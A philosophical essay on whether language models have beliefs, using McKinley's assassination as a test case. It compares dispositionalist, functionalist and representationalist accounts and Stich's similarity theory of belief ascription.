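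The model in the McKinley example responds fittingly to all seven kinds of query and would continue to do so, so it meets all five conditions about as well as anything could. In less clear cases, whether a model has a belief* depends largely on what counts as "frequently" and "rarely". Schwitzgebel gives no numbers and regards the vagueness as an advantage, since our concepts of human beliefs and personality traits are vague too. He recommends attributing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

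In March 2025 he judged that language models did not in general meet these conditions, because they made things up too often, changed their answers and drew inconsistent inferences. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes chose one, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. This is fairly weak evidence, because many people have no settled view on such questions either. His other example is stronger. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron. It then explained that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, "which is iron". Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. A model that contradicts itself in this way within a single reply doesn't believe* either answer.

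But Schwitzgebel found that the same generation of models was very stable on widely shared knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and good at using it in inferences. He thought this was probably enough for belief*. McKinley's assassination is less famous, but it is the same sort of fact. OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced both models he tested, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that highly capable models are now coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. His verdict is therefore useful mainly as an example of how to apply the conditions.

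### Between believing and not believing

Since people can partly match a stereotype, they can also be somewhere between believing a proposition and not believing it. Schwitzgebel imagines Ellen, who learned Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when it refers to a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she will make mistakes in conversation.

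Ellen asserts the rule with full confidence in some situations and speaks as though it were false in others. This is different from having a middling degree of belief, such as 60 per cent confidence. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Another of his cases is closer to the McKinley example. A child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there. We might say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, but perhaps not otherwise. A model would be in a similar position if it affirmed that McKinley was assassinated whenever anyone asked, but listed him under natural causes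 when it sorted the presidents by how they died.

### Whether belief requires consciousness

If the model in the McKinley example has no conscious experiences, it too is at best an in-between case on Schwitzgebel's view, however well it answers. It has the behavioural dispositions, and cognitive ones that show up in behaviour, but it would feel no surprise on reading that McKinley retired peacefully and no confidence when correcting a user. These experiences are an important part of the stereotype for belief but not part of the definition of belief*, so the model can be a perfect example of a system that believes* while being only a borderline example of one that believes.

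Schwitzgebel includes experience for the same pragmatic reason that he excludes architecture. When we ask what a friend believes, we want to know what she privately thinks and feels as well as what she will do. He supports this with the example of someone who says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite. The example is persuasive, but the person in it has an experience that conflicts with their behaviour. A case with no experience at all is less clear, and Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions about it to differ.

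Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call views like his "wide dispositionalism" and views that leave out experience "narrow dispositionalism". They quote a narrow definition from Stalnaker, on which believing a proposition is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose the model wants to inform its users. Telling them that McKinley was assassinated would satisfy that desire if he was, so its answers fit the definition whether or not it feels anything. But some narrow dispositionalists might require bodily action as well as words, in which case a robot could have beliefs but a model that only produces text could not.

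Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow view. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel also uses an alien example, but his alien reacts with horror to something it sees, so the example doesn't help to decide whether a creature without feelings could have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that, as far as they know, he hasn't shown that experience explains anything that cognitive dispositions can't. Schwitzgebel includes experience because of what we care about when we attribute beliefs, but he concedes that we often care much more about behaviour than about inner life, and he has no strong objection to someone who defends a purely behavioural account on those grounds.

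Smithies defends a stricter view in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, on which believing something is feeling convinced of it or being disposed to feel convinced. On this view, a model incapable of any feeling would have no beliefs, and would not even be a borderline case.

Schwitzgebel suspects that everyday language will settle the matter before philosophers do. Suppose someone moves pills out of their usual drawer while a robot that helps nurses is out of the room. If the robot goes to that drawer and then asks whether anybody has moved the pills, people will naturally say that it thought they were there. They may at first mean this loosely, but that qualification is awkward to keep making in speech, and in time "believes" may come to cover such robots. It would then be true to say that they have beliefs, but only because the word had changed its meaning. People who wanted to ask about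 consciousness would need another word.

### Whether stored states must explain the dispositions

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that beliefs cause behaviour and dispositions by themselves do not. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to go to the fridge produces no movement until a mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a stored representation. A dispositionalist could reply that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it is hopeless to look for a particular kind of brain state for each belief. The natural alternative is a mental representation, and a dispositionalist who accepts this has more or less adopted representationalism, the view Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold.

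In one of their examples, people who have to make a pile of spades and clubs sort playing cards faster and with fewer mistakes than people who have to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles are identical, so the difference must come from how people represent the task. A dispositionalist who says that the second group is disposed to sort slowly only restates the result. Similarly, if a model in the McKinley example answered the direct question correctly but had trouble with its negation, describing the pattern wouldn't explain it.

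Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also explain in-between cases. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. They suggest that she has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate parts of her mind, and that different situations activate different ones. They agree that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that he will wash his dishes, but they deny that his conscientiousness is part of the mechanism that makes him do it. So they think the comparison with personality traits shows that a dispositional account of belief leaves out the mechanism that produces behavior.

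Schwitzgebel replies that research into human cognitive architecture produces a science of human beings, or perhaps of mammals. An account of belief in general must also be able to cover aliens and AI systems. He thinks even someone who doubts that AI systems have beliefs shouldn't rule it out merely because their architecture is different. He also denies that explaining an action by a belief requires a hidden inner cause, since we can truly say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

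He allows that something inside a system produces its dispositions, and that it might be a stored representation. He and his critics could therefore agree about everything that happens inside a language model and still disagree about which part of it is the belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's objection gives more reason to look for an explanation of the dispositions than to think that this explanation must be part of what belief is.

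Dispositionalists and representationalists also disagree about how minds work. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that if beliefs are stored representations, it should be possible to say which one causes a particular action. When someone puts McKinley in the right column, the cause might be a representation that he was assassinated, that an anarchist shot him, or that he was one of four presidents to be murdered. Schwitzgebel doubts that there has to be an answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat what is stored as a question that experiments can answer. If people store the belief that there are eight planets but have to work out that there are fewer than 127, they should usually take longer to judge the second claim.

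In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers could point to the structure a person has when she believes her daughter is at school. By 2022, he thought that such a discovery would weaken his argument but might not destroy it.

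## Belief as an internal state with a certain role

Functionalists hold that beliefs are among the internal states that produce a system's dispositions, and they define a belief by what it does, whatever it is made of. Evidence produces a belief, which then combines with other beliefs in inference and with desires to produce action. On this account, the model believes that McKinley was assassinated if it has a state that came from evidence of the assassination, leads to conclusions when combined with other beliefs, such as a belief about when he died, and produces answers when combined with whatever desires the model has.

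### Defining several states at once

This definition looks circular, because it explains belief partly in terms of desire, and any similar definition of desire would have to mention belief. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one in front of her only if she believes it is an ice cream. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to avoid the circle by defining all the states together.

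His example is a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's story, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners didn't know beforehand what "X", "Y" and "Z" meant, but the story gives each of the three a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

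Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. He collects the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another, and replaces the names of the mental states with variables. A tiny version for McKinley might have three platitudes:

1. Reading reliable reports that McKinley was assassinated tends to cause state B.
2. A pupil's request for help with history tends to cause state D.
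3. B and D together tend to cause one to tell the pupil that McKinley was assassinated.

If we write these three together as T(B, D), the theory is that ∃B ∃D T(B, D), meaning that some pair of states stands in these relations. The belief is whatever state plays the part of B, and the desire to help is whatever state plays the part of D. The definition is no longer circular, because the platitudes now mention only reports, requests, answers and causes. Three platitudes are far too few, because the states of a vending machine are related in much the same way. A coin causes one state, a button causes another, and together they release a drink. The full list would cover how B combines with thousands of other beliefs and desires. It would also cover all beliefs at once, since Lewis thinks of believing as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature relates objects to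 numbers.

Lewis allows different states to play these roles in different creatures, so it doesn't matter that a language model has no neurons. The platitudes don't all have to be true either. A detective who got one of the times wrong would still have been talking about Plum. Similarly, the names of mental states apply to whatever fits the platitudes best, provided it fits well enough. Lewis gives no rule for how good the fit must be. A language model that only handles text is a poor fit for the platitudes about seeing and moving, unless we count the text it receives as a stimulus and the text it produces as a response.

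The requirement that evidence produce the belief raises another difficulty. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they might not store any beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. If a user pasted in convincing evidence that McKinley's doctors had covered up a natural death, the model could change its answer, although in the next conversation it would again say that he was assassinated. A person with severe amnesia might do the same, and we would still say she had beliefs. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, if Helton is right, only the model's temporary activations might count as beliefs, not what its weights store.

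### A machine that looks up every answer

The main argument that behaviour isn't enough comes from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He considers defining intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then imagines a machine that satisfies the definition without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would respond to every query about McKinley as well as the model does, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence.

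For a functionalist, the machine doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated, because nothing in it has the role of that belief. Its answers to "Was McKinley assassinated?" and to the question about 1905 are in separate entries, and no single state contributes to both. If someone changed the first entry to "No", the second would stay the same.

Block allows that a mind could work differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who talked and traded with us but processed information differently. So he can accept Schwitzgebel's argument about schmelief, which shows that an unusual architecture needn't rule out belief, and still say that looking up answers is the wrong kind of process.

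The argument doesn't establish functionalism either. In Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists accuse behaviourists of "liberalism", attributing minds to things that don't have them, but Block suspects functionalists of the same fault. He imagines a body run by a crowd of tiny people who imitate the organisation of a human mind, and doubts that it would have a mind. Some functionalists reply that such details don't matter if they make no difference to behaviour, and the look-up machine is meant to counter that reply.

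Nobody could build the machine. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations a hundred words long, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The definition still fails, because it has to be correct for possible machines as well as actual ones. But if a computer that fits in a building can talk sensibly about almost anything, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of the right internal processes, even if it isn't enough for belief by itself. The evidence has to be broad, though, because a machine could easily store a list of answers to twenty questions about McKinley.

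Interpretationists can reply that the machine does have beliefs, since supposing that it believes McKinley was assassinated would predict its answers as well as the same supposition about the model predicts the model's. This is consistent, but many people will take it as a reason to reject interpretationism. Interpretationists can instead reply that the answers are best explained by the beliefs of the programmers, who worked out every reply in advance. That seems right about the machine, but it adds a condition to the pure view by making belief depend on where the behaviour came from.

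### Whether a language model is a look-up table

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models can't be explained entirely as compressed tables of patterns from their training text, because a table contains only what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12.

One of his examples is a model called Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Its moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

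In another experiment, researchers gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the codes and names were paired at random. When the researchers rotated the colour space, which changed the pairs but kept the relations between colours, the model scored 36 per cent. This result is hard to explain by memorisation alone, although a score of about a third suggests a fairly rough grasp of colour.

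The writer Ted Chiang has compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that they store a compressed and inexact copy of it. Yetman replies that compression may be how a model comes to represent things. A rule for multiplying is much shorter than a large multiplication table. Similarly, a model with limited space might do better to store the fact that McKinley was assassinated once, and use it to predict thousands of sentences, than to store each sentence separately. This is some reason to expect a single state behind the twenty answers, but it doesn't show that there is one.

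Generalisation doesn't show this either. Yetman imagines Maha, who collects her children from school on a route she has never driven. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. Othello-GPT may rely partly on thousands of narrow rules. And a model has to memorise how McKinley died, because it can't work that out by generalising. People have to memorise it too, and they still believe it. The functionalist cares whether the model uses the memorised fact when it answers other questions.

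### Goldstein and Levinstein's two-part test

Goldstein and Levinstein, whose paper appeared in July 2026, split the question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that a model with both would have beliefs and desires. They dropped that sentence from the published version, though they still hold that representations alone aren't enough.

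Goldstein and Levinstein use "representation" to mean a pattern of activations that is true if the world is one way and false if it is another. They test language models against several theories because philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state this property.

**Informational theories** hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Fred Dretske required the state to make a fact certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that it make the fact more probable. Yetman uses mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

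This formula can't be applied to McKinley's death alone, because there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so we have to consider a range of cases. Eight American presidents have died in office, four of them by assassination, so the question of whether one picked at random was assassinated carries one bit of uncertainty. A pattern of activations that appeared for exactly those four would carry the whole bit. If it appeared for three of them and one of the other four, it would carry only about 0.19 bits. In Othello-GPT, researchers could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

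**Causal theories.** Carrying information isn't enough, because a state can carry information that has no effect on behaviour. Yetman gives the example of his map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, though he doesn't use that information to find his way. Jerry Fodor required representations to cause behaviour. To test this in the McKinley example, researchers would have to find the relevant state and edit it to represent a natural death. If the state causes the model's behaviour, the model should then answer "No" to the direct question and move McKinley to another column when it sorts the presidents. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board, its moves changed to suit the altered position.

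In the published version, Goldstein and Levinstein add studies that trace whole chains of causes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately, and the same core features were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. A model that worked this way for McKinley wouldn't need to learn about his assassination separately in each language.

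Other causal theories require a state to be produced through the right causal connection to what it represents, and a language model has had no direct contact with McKinley. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection can run through other people's writing, much as Mandelkern and Linzen argue about names. Historians today also rely on written records for their knowledge of McKinley, though unlike a text-only model, they have seen people and guns.

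Fodor also thought that representations should interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence for this is more mixed. Some models that learned that A is B couldn't infer that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model with this weakness might name Leon Czolgosz when asked who killed McKinley, but have no answer when asked whom Czolgosz killed. It is hard to say that such a model has a belief about the two men that it can use in inference.

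**Structural theories.** A map represents a city because the distances between its symbols correspond to distances between places. On a structural theory, relations between a model's internal states must likewise correspond to relations between the things they represent. For example, its states for the presidents might group McKinley with Lincoln, Garfield and Kennedy because all four were assassinated, and place him between Garfield and Kennedy by date of death. The colour experiment suggests that models have some such structure, and researchers have found that the activations of Llama-2 models correspond to the locations of places and the dates of events. But structure alone can't determine what a state is about, because many things share the same structure. A diagram of four presidents in order of death could equally represent four stations on a railway line.

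**Teleosemantic theories.** On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on why it was selected. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection preserved it because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for these theories to apply, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. In the McKinley example, training would have to have kept some pattern in the weights because it helped the model keep track of how McKinley died.

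But it might have survived because it kept track of what people write about how McKinley died. For such a well-documented event, training would favour either function equally. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world is a good way to predict text about it. In 2026 they added some evidence from experiments in which researchers trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state of the process was. The results make it plausible that a model tracks the events behind the text, but they don't show that it does so in McKinley's case, because the processes were artificial and far simpler than history. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text.

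Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, though they are more cautious in the second version of their paper. There they discuss more failures, such as a logic puzzle about birthdays that GPT-4o couldn't solve in slightly altered forms. They also say that these conditions come in degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little. None of their evidence concerns McKinley. It supports the view that models have some representations, which makes a representation of his assassination more likely, but one would still have to find it.

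### Whether answering questions is enough action

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about dispositions to act. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, because it is hard to see a model as pursuing any one goal if small changes of wording produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, the view Goldstein shares with Lederman, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the varied answers. A model with such a goal would sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

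They think representationalists will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. But representationalists also need the internal state to be stable, because a state that guided the model's answers under one wording and not under another would hardly play the role of a belief.

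The McKinley example assumes stable answers, which avoids part of this problem, but part remains because stable answers don't show that the model wants anything. If the model answers every question in order to inform the user, its supposed desire never changes, so we can't tell a belief that combines with a desire from a simple tendency to say that McKinley was assassinated.

A better test would keep the belief fixed and change the goal. Suppose a teacher asks the model for three plausible wrong answers to how McKinley died. A model that believes he was assassinated should offer answers such as pneumonia, a riding accident and a stroke, and leave out assassination. The state that usually makes it write "assassinated" would now make it avoid the word. This is much closer to the role that functionalists describe, and it involves only text. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a person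 who could act only through text might still have beliefs and desires. Text seems to offer enough room for action, though a model that only answered direct questions would probably use very little of it.

In the preprint, their main evidence about action came from games. For example, GPT-3 offered its partner a larger share of some money if GPT-3 had previously been the one receiving offers. In 2026 they added evidence from systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. These systems divide a goal into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. Suppose a museum asked one to correct its database of presidents. The system might find pneumonia beside McKinley's name, change it to assassination, and then fix the timeline that depended on that entry. Here the state would combine with a goal to produce a series of actions, few of which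 would involve stating how McKinley died.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about such systems. First, the systems' goals come from the user's instructions. This seems the weakest reason, since employees also work towards goals set by others and still want to finish the job. Second, each session starts afresh, so the systems don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. This matters for what a system learns during a task, but not much for McKinley, because the weights would supply the same information in every session.

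Their third reason, which draws on work by Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Training may give these systems competing tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt, with no coherent set of desires behind them. This matters for belief because Lewis defines belief and desire together and holds that either all the names of mental states refer to something or none do. If nothing in the system comes close enough to playing the role of desire, then on his definition nothing in it is a belief either, however well it represents McKinley's death. A functionalist who wants to say that the model believes McKinley was assassinated therefore has to show that it also wants something, even if only for the museum's database to be correct.

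## Stich's argument that a repeated sentence need not express a belief

Functionalists identify a belief by how it would interact with other mental states, whether or not the believer has those states. Stephen Stich (1983) argues that this leaves something out in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. His main example is a belief about McKinley, which he discusses through the story of Mrs. T, a real woman who worked for his family when he was a child.

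### Mrs. T and Paul

As a young woman Mrs. T followed politics closely, and McKinley's assassination shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would often recount it and explain its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting, or who had won a Senate race. Later she forgot what presidents do and who George Washington was. A few weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She couldn't remember what dying was or say whether she had died. When the questioner went back to McKinley, she was still sure he was assassinated.

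Almost everyone who heard the case from Stich said that by then she no longer believed it. He agrees, because she didn't know what an assassination was or understand the difference between life and death.

Stich simplifies the real case by supposing that the disease erased Mrs. T's memories but left her reasoning intact. If someone restored her other beliefs, the state that makes her say "McKinley was assassinated" would combine with them as before, and she would again conclude that McKinley was dead. A functionalist who looks only at how a state would interact with others therefore has to say that she still has the belief. Stich concludes that she does not, because what a belief can be said to be about depends on the believer's other beliefs, a view philosophers call holism.

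A functionalist could reply that linking assassination with death is part of what it takes to believe anything about assassinations, rather than a separate belief. On this view, Mrs. T has lost that link, so her state no longer has its old role. This seems reasonable for death, but the functionalist then has to say which other links are essential. Remembering the assassin's name surely isn't, but it's less clear whether someone must remember that assassins kill deliberately.

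Stich's second case removes the further worry that Mrs. T's general decline is affecting our judgement. Paul is an ordinary man of our time who, by some strange accident, has a single sentence of future science in his head: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." He sometimes says it aloud. If he learned the rest of the theory, the sentence would work in his mind just as it does in the minds of the future scientists. But for now it connects with nothing, and Stich thinks we would hardly call it a belief. Stich's eight-year-old son is in a similar position when he says that E = mc². The boy may one day use these words to express what a physicist believes, but he will have to learn a good deal of physics first.

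Mrs. T could have answered "What happened to McKinley?" correctly twenty times in a row, so her case shows that reliably producing a true sentence isn't enough for belief. It doesn't show that stable endorsement isn't enough, because she didn't have it. She would have failed the question about 1905 and probably the paraphrase too. Dispositionalists can accept Stich's verdict, since she had lost most of the dispositions that go with the belief. To argue that even a full set of correct answers isn't enough, one needs a case like Block's look-up machine.

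### Ascribing a belief by comparison with oneself

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the book, Stich explains why other beliefs matter. Suppose Ruth says that her neighbour believes that McKinley was assassinated. On Stich's account, she claims that the neighbour has a belief and shows which one with a small skit, uttering the sentence that someone with that belief might utter. Stich compares this to saying "the sergeant went like that" while waving one's hand. Ruth's remark means roughly that her neighbour is in a belief state similar to the one that would be centrally responsible if she now sincerely said "McKinley was assassinated".

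Stich lists three main respects in which two belief states can be similar:

- **Causal pattern.** The states interact in similar ways with perception, with other mental states and with behaviour. He treats this as the basic kind of similarity, since we look for the others only when two states are at least roughly alike in this way.
- **Related beliefs.** The states belong to similar networks of belief. Stich calls this ideological similarity, though it has nothing to do with politics. It is what Mrs. T lost.
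- **Reference.** The words that the two people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things.

A difference in reference can make two people's beliefs different even when everything else matches. Stich imagines Tom, a modern American who knows a few facts about President Eisenhower but has only ever heard him called "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, knows exactly the same facts about a different politician, Reginald Angell-James, whose nickname was also "Ike". Each says that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Most of the people Stich asked were inclined to say that Tom and Dick have different beliefs, because they are talking about different men.

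Similarity comes in degrees, which explains why there was no particular day on which Mrs. T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Her state gradually became less like the one that makes other people say he was. Judgements of similarity also depend on what one is interested in. Stich points out that the Soviet Union was more similar to Canada if the topic was climate and to Cuba if it was politics.

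He uses this to produce the opposite verdict about Mrs. T. Suppose she sees her husband wired to a chair and screaming, apparently from electric shocks. A man tells her that she can stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes McKinley was assassinated. Nothing in her has changed since the earlier conversation, but we now care whether she can draw a simple inference, and no longer whether she understands death.

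The example is a little less convincing than Stich suggests. Mrs. T could choose the right button by noticing that the man had used the same words she keeps repeating, as someone might match two words in a language she can't read. A better test would be to ask her to press red if an assassin killed McKinley. But the general point doesn't depend on this example. Stich also imagines two quiz show producers who want a small girl called Alice to miss the grand prize. One suggests asking her about Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that E = mc². It would be silly to reply that she hasn't studied any physics.

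### Mrs. T's questions and the language model

Stich's two chapters are about people and animals and mention computers only briefly. Applying his account to the McKinley example therefore extends it in a way he might not accept.

The model can correctly answer the questions that defeated Mrs. T, including whether McKinley is dead, what an assassination is and whether an assassinated person dies. The only awkward question is whether the model itself has died, and a sensible reply would mention how a computer program differs from a person. So the model doesn't fail in the way she did. Judged by how many related statements it can supply, it is closer to Mrs. T in her prime than most people are.

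Similarity in related beliefs, however, requires that the model have beliefs, and a critic may say that its account of death is just more text. Mrs. T couldn't explain her one sentence about McKinley, whereas the model, on this view, has billions of sentences that explain one another but express no beliefs. Asking the model more about McKinley won't answer this critic, because its replies will be sentences too. A response to the critic has to appeal to causal pattern and reference instead.

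The obvious difference in causal pattern is that a text-only model can't see or touch anything, but an example from Stich suggests that this matters less than one might expect. If someone tells Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we naturally say that both come to believe the same thing, even though they could check it only in very different ways. The judgement becomes shakier if the cat is auburn with light blue eyes and the listener has been blind from birth. McKinley's assassination is more like the plain cat in this respect, since people today also know of it only at second hand. However, Keller had a body and could have felt the cat, so her case doesn't show that a system with no senses could share our beliefs.

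Inference matters more. Stich imagines nine men, Dave¹ to Dave⁹, who have suddenly lost their powers of inference to different degrees. Dave¹ can no longer chain two conditionals together. Dave⁸ still affirms that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, but when he learns that it is raining, he doesn't conclude that he should take it. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave⁸ no longer believes the conditional. The models that mishandled "not" in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues somewhat resemble the Daves. The model in the McKinley example handles negation correctly, so those errors aren't a reason to deny that it has the belief, though a similar failure elsewhere would weaken the comparison with a human believer.

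Reference is harder to judge. Stich borrows an example from Jerry Fodor in which one computer program simulates the Six Day War and another a game of chess. By an unlikely accident, the two programs are identical once translated into machine code. We could not then determine from the machine's workings alone whether its states are about tanks or bishops. Stich adds that we would need to know how the machine is embedded in the world. By this reasoning, we could never establish that any of the model's states is about McKinley just by looking at how those states interact.

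However, people can refer to things they have had very little contact with. Stich describes John, an American who has never knowingly seen chicory and couldn't tell it from endive. When John says "chicory is bitter", he is still talking about chicory, because that is what Americans use the word for. Robin, an equally ignorant Englishman, says the same thing but is talking about endive, because (as Stich tells it) the British use the two names the other way round. If a language model can take part in a community's use of words as John does, its "McKinley" refers to McKinley, but if it can't, it is more like Fodor's program. Bender and Koller disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about whether it can.

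Stich doesn't claim that his list of similarities is complete. He mentions John Haugeland's argument that computer programs don't really understand the stories they answer questions about, because they have no sense of themselves as lasting beings and no concern about who they are. Stich thinks Haugeland at least tempts us to agree, and he explains this by the choice of context. When the topic is guilt or embarrassment, it matters a great deal that a program has no self-image to threaten. Someone who thinks about how deeply the assassination shocked the young Mrs. T may feel the same doubt about a language model.

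### Dogs and language models

Stich (1979) had already discussed another kind of creature that is like us in some ways and unlike us in others. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* gives an argument on each side. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs in the right place. It is hard to explain this without saying that he wants the bone and believes it is there. It would also be surprising if beliefs explained human behaviour but not the behaviour of animals so closely related to us. But Fido doesn't know what bones are for or where they come from. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and a convincing plastic bone covered in flavoured soya would fool him. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones, and if we can't say what Fido believes, we can hardly use his beliefs to explain what he does.

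The philosopher David Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might eventually discover exactly what dogs believe. Stich disagreed because he thought the problem came from how we assign content to beliefs, not from ignorance about dogs. In 1979 he concluded that the question of whether animals have beliefs was moot. Four years later he decided that this wasn't quite right. The sentence "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the oak tree" is true when we only want to know why Fido is barking at the tree, but it can be false when someone asks whether Fido knows that squirrels are animals.

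The language model differs from us in almost the opposite way to Fido. Fido sees, smells, wants things and acts on what he perceives, so he has much of the causal pattern but very few of the related beliefs. The model can answer questions about where bones come from, what they are for and which ones are in the middle ear, but it has never wanted one. If Stich is right about dogs, it would be odd to insist that the model simply does or doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated. A museum choosing a system to answer visitors' questions is in much the same position as the quiz-show producers and can truly say that the model believes it, while a philosopher who wants to know whether the model understands what it is to die may be right to say that it doesn't believe it.

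This doesn't make every answer correct. A person who says that the model believes McKinley died of pneumonia is wrong in any ordinary context. Also, before any comparison can be made, Stich's account, like the functionalist's, requires that the state belong to a system with roughly the right overall organisation. If nothing in the model plays the part of desire, as Goldstein and Levinstein think is possible, changing the context won't make up for its absence.

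### From similarity to the claim that there are no beliefs

Stich's account of how we ascribe beliefs was part of a larger argument against using the concept of belief in science, and some readers took that argument further. A person can accept the account and reject the larger argument, or accept both and reject what those readers added.

One step in Stich's argument is the claim that ascriptions of belief are relative to the observer. If Ruth describes her neighbour's beliefs by comparing him with herself, whether she is right depends partly on what she is like. The claim rests largely on intuitions about cases such as Mrs. T's, and in *Replies to Critics* Stich admits that his only evidence was his own intuitions and those of a handful of colleagues and graduate students. He had since become sceptical of that method, because a growing body of research suggested that philosophers' intuitions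 often differ from other people's. He also notes that not everyone accepts his interpretation of Mrs. T. Even if he is right about how we describe beliefs, it doesn't follow that the states themselves depend on the observer. Similarly, a town's location doesn't depend on the speaker, even though whether it counts as "nearby" does.

Stich next argues that belief has no place in a mature science of the mind. Tom and Dick would behave alike in almost any situation, yet we say that their beliefs differ. We may also use the same words for the beliefs of a physicist, a child and a dog, whose minds work very differently. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, gives a related argument. If two people are exact physical duplicates, the same psychological explanation should account for what each of them does. But if one of them lives on a distant planet where "Eisenhower" names somebody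 else, their beliefs are about different men. Stich concludes that an explanation of behaviour shouldn't sort mental states the way everyday talk of belief does. He says the argument attracted a fair amount of attention, "very little of it favorable". Some critics deny that psychology should ignore a person's surroundings, and others deny that the duplicates' beliefs differ in the way he says.

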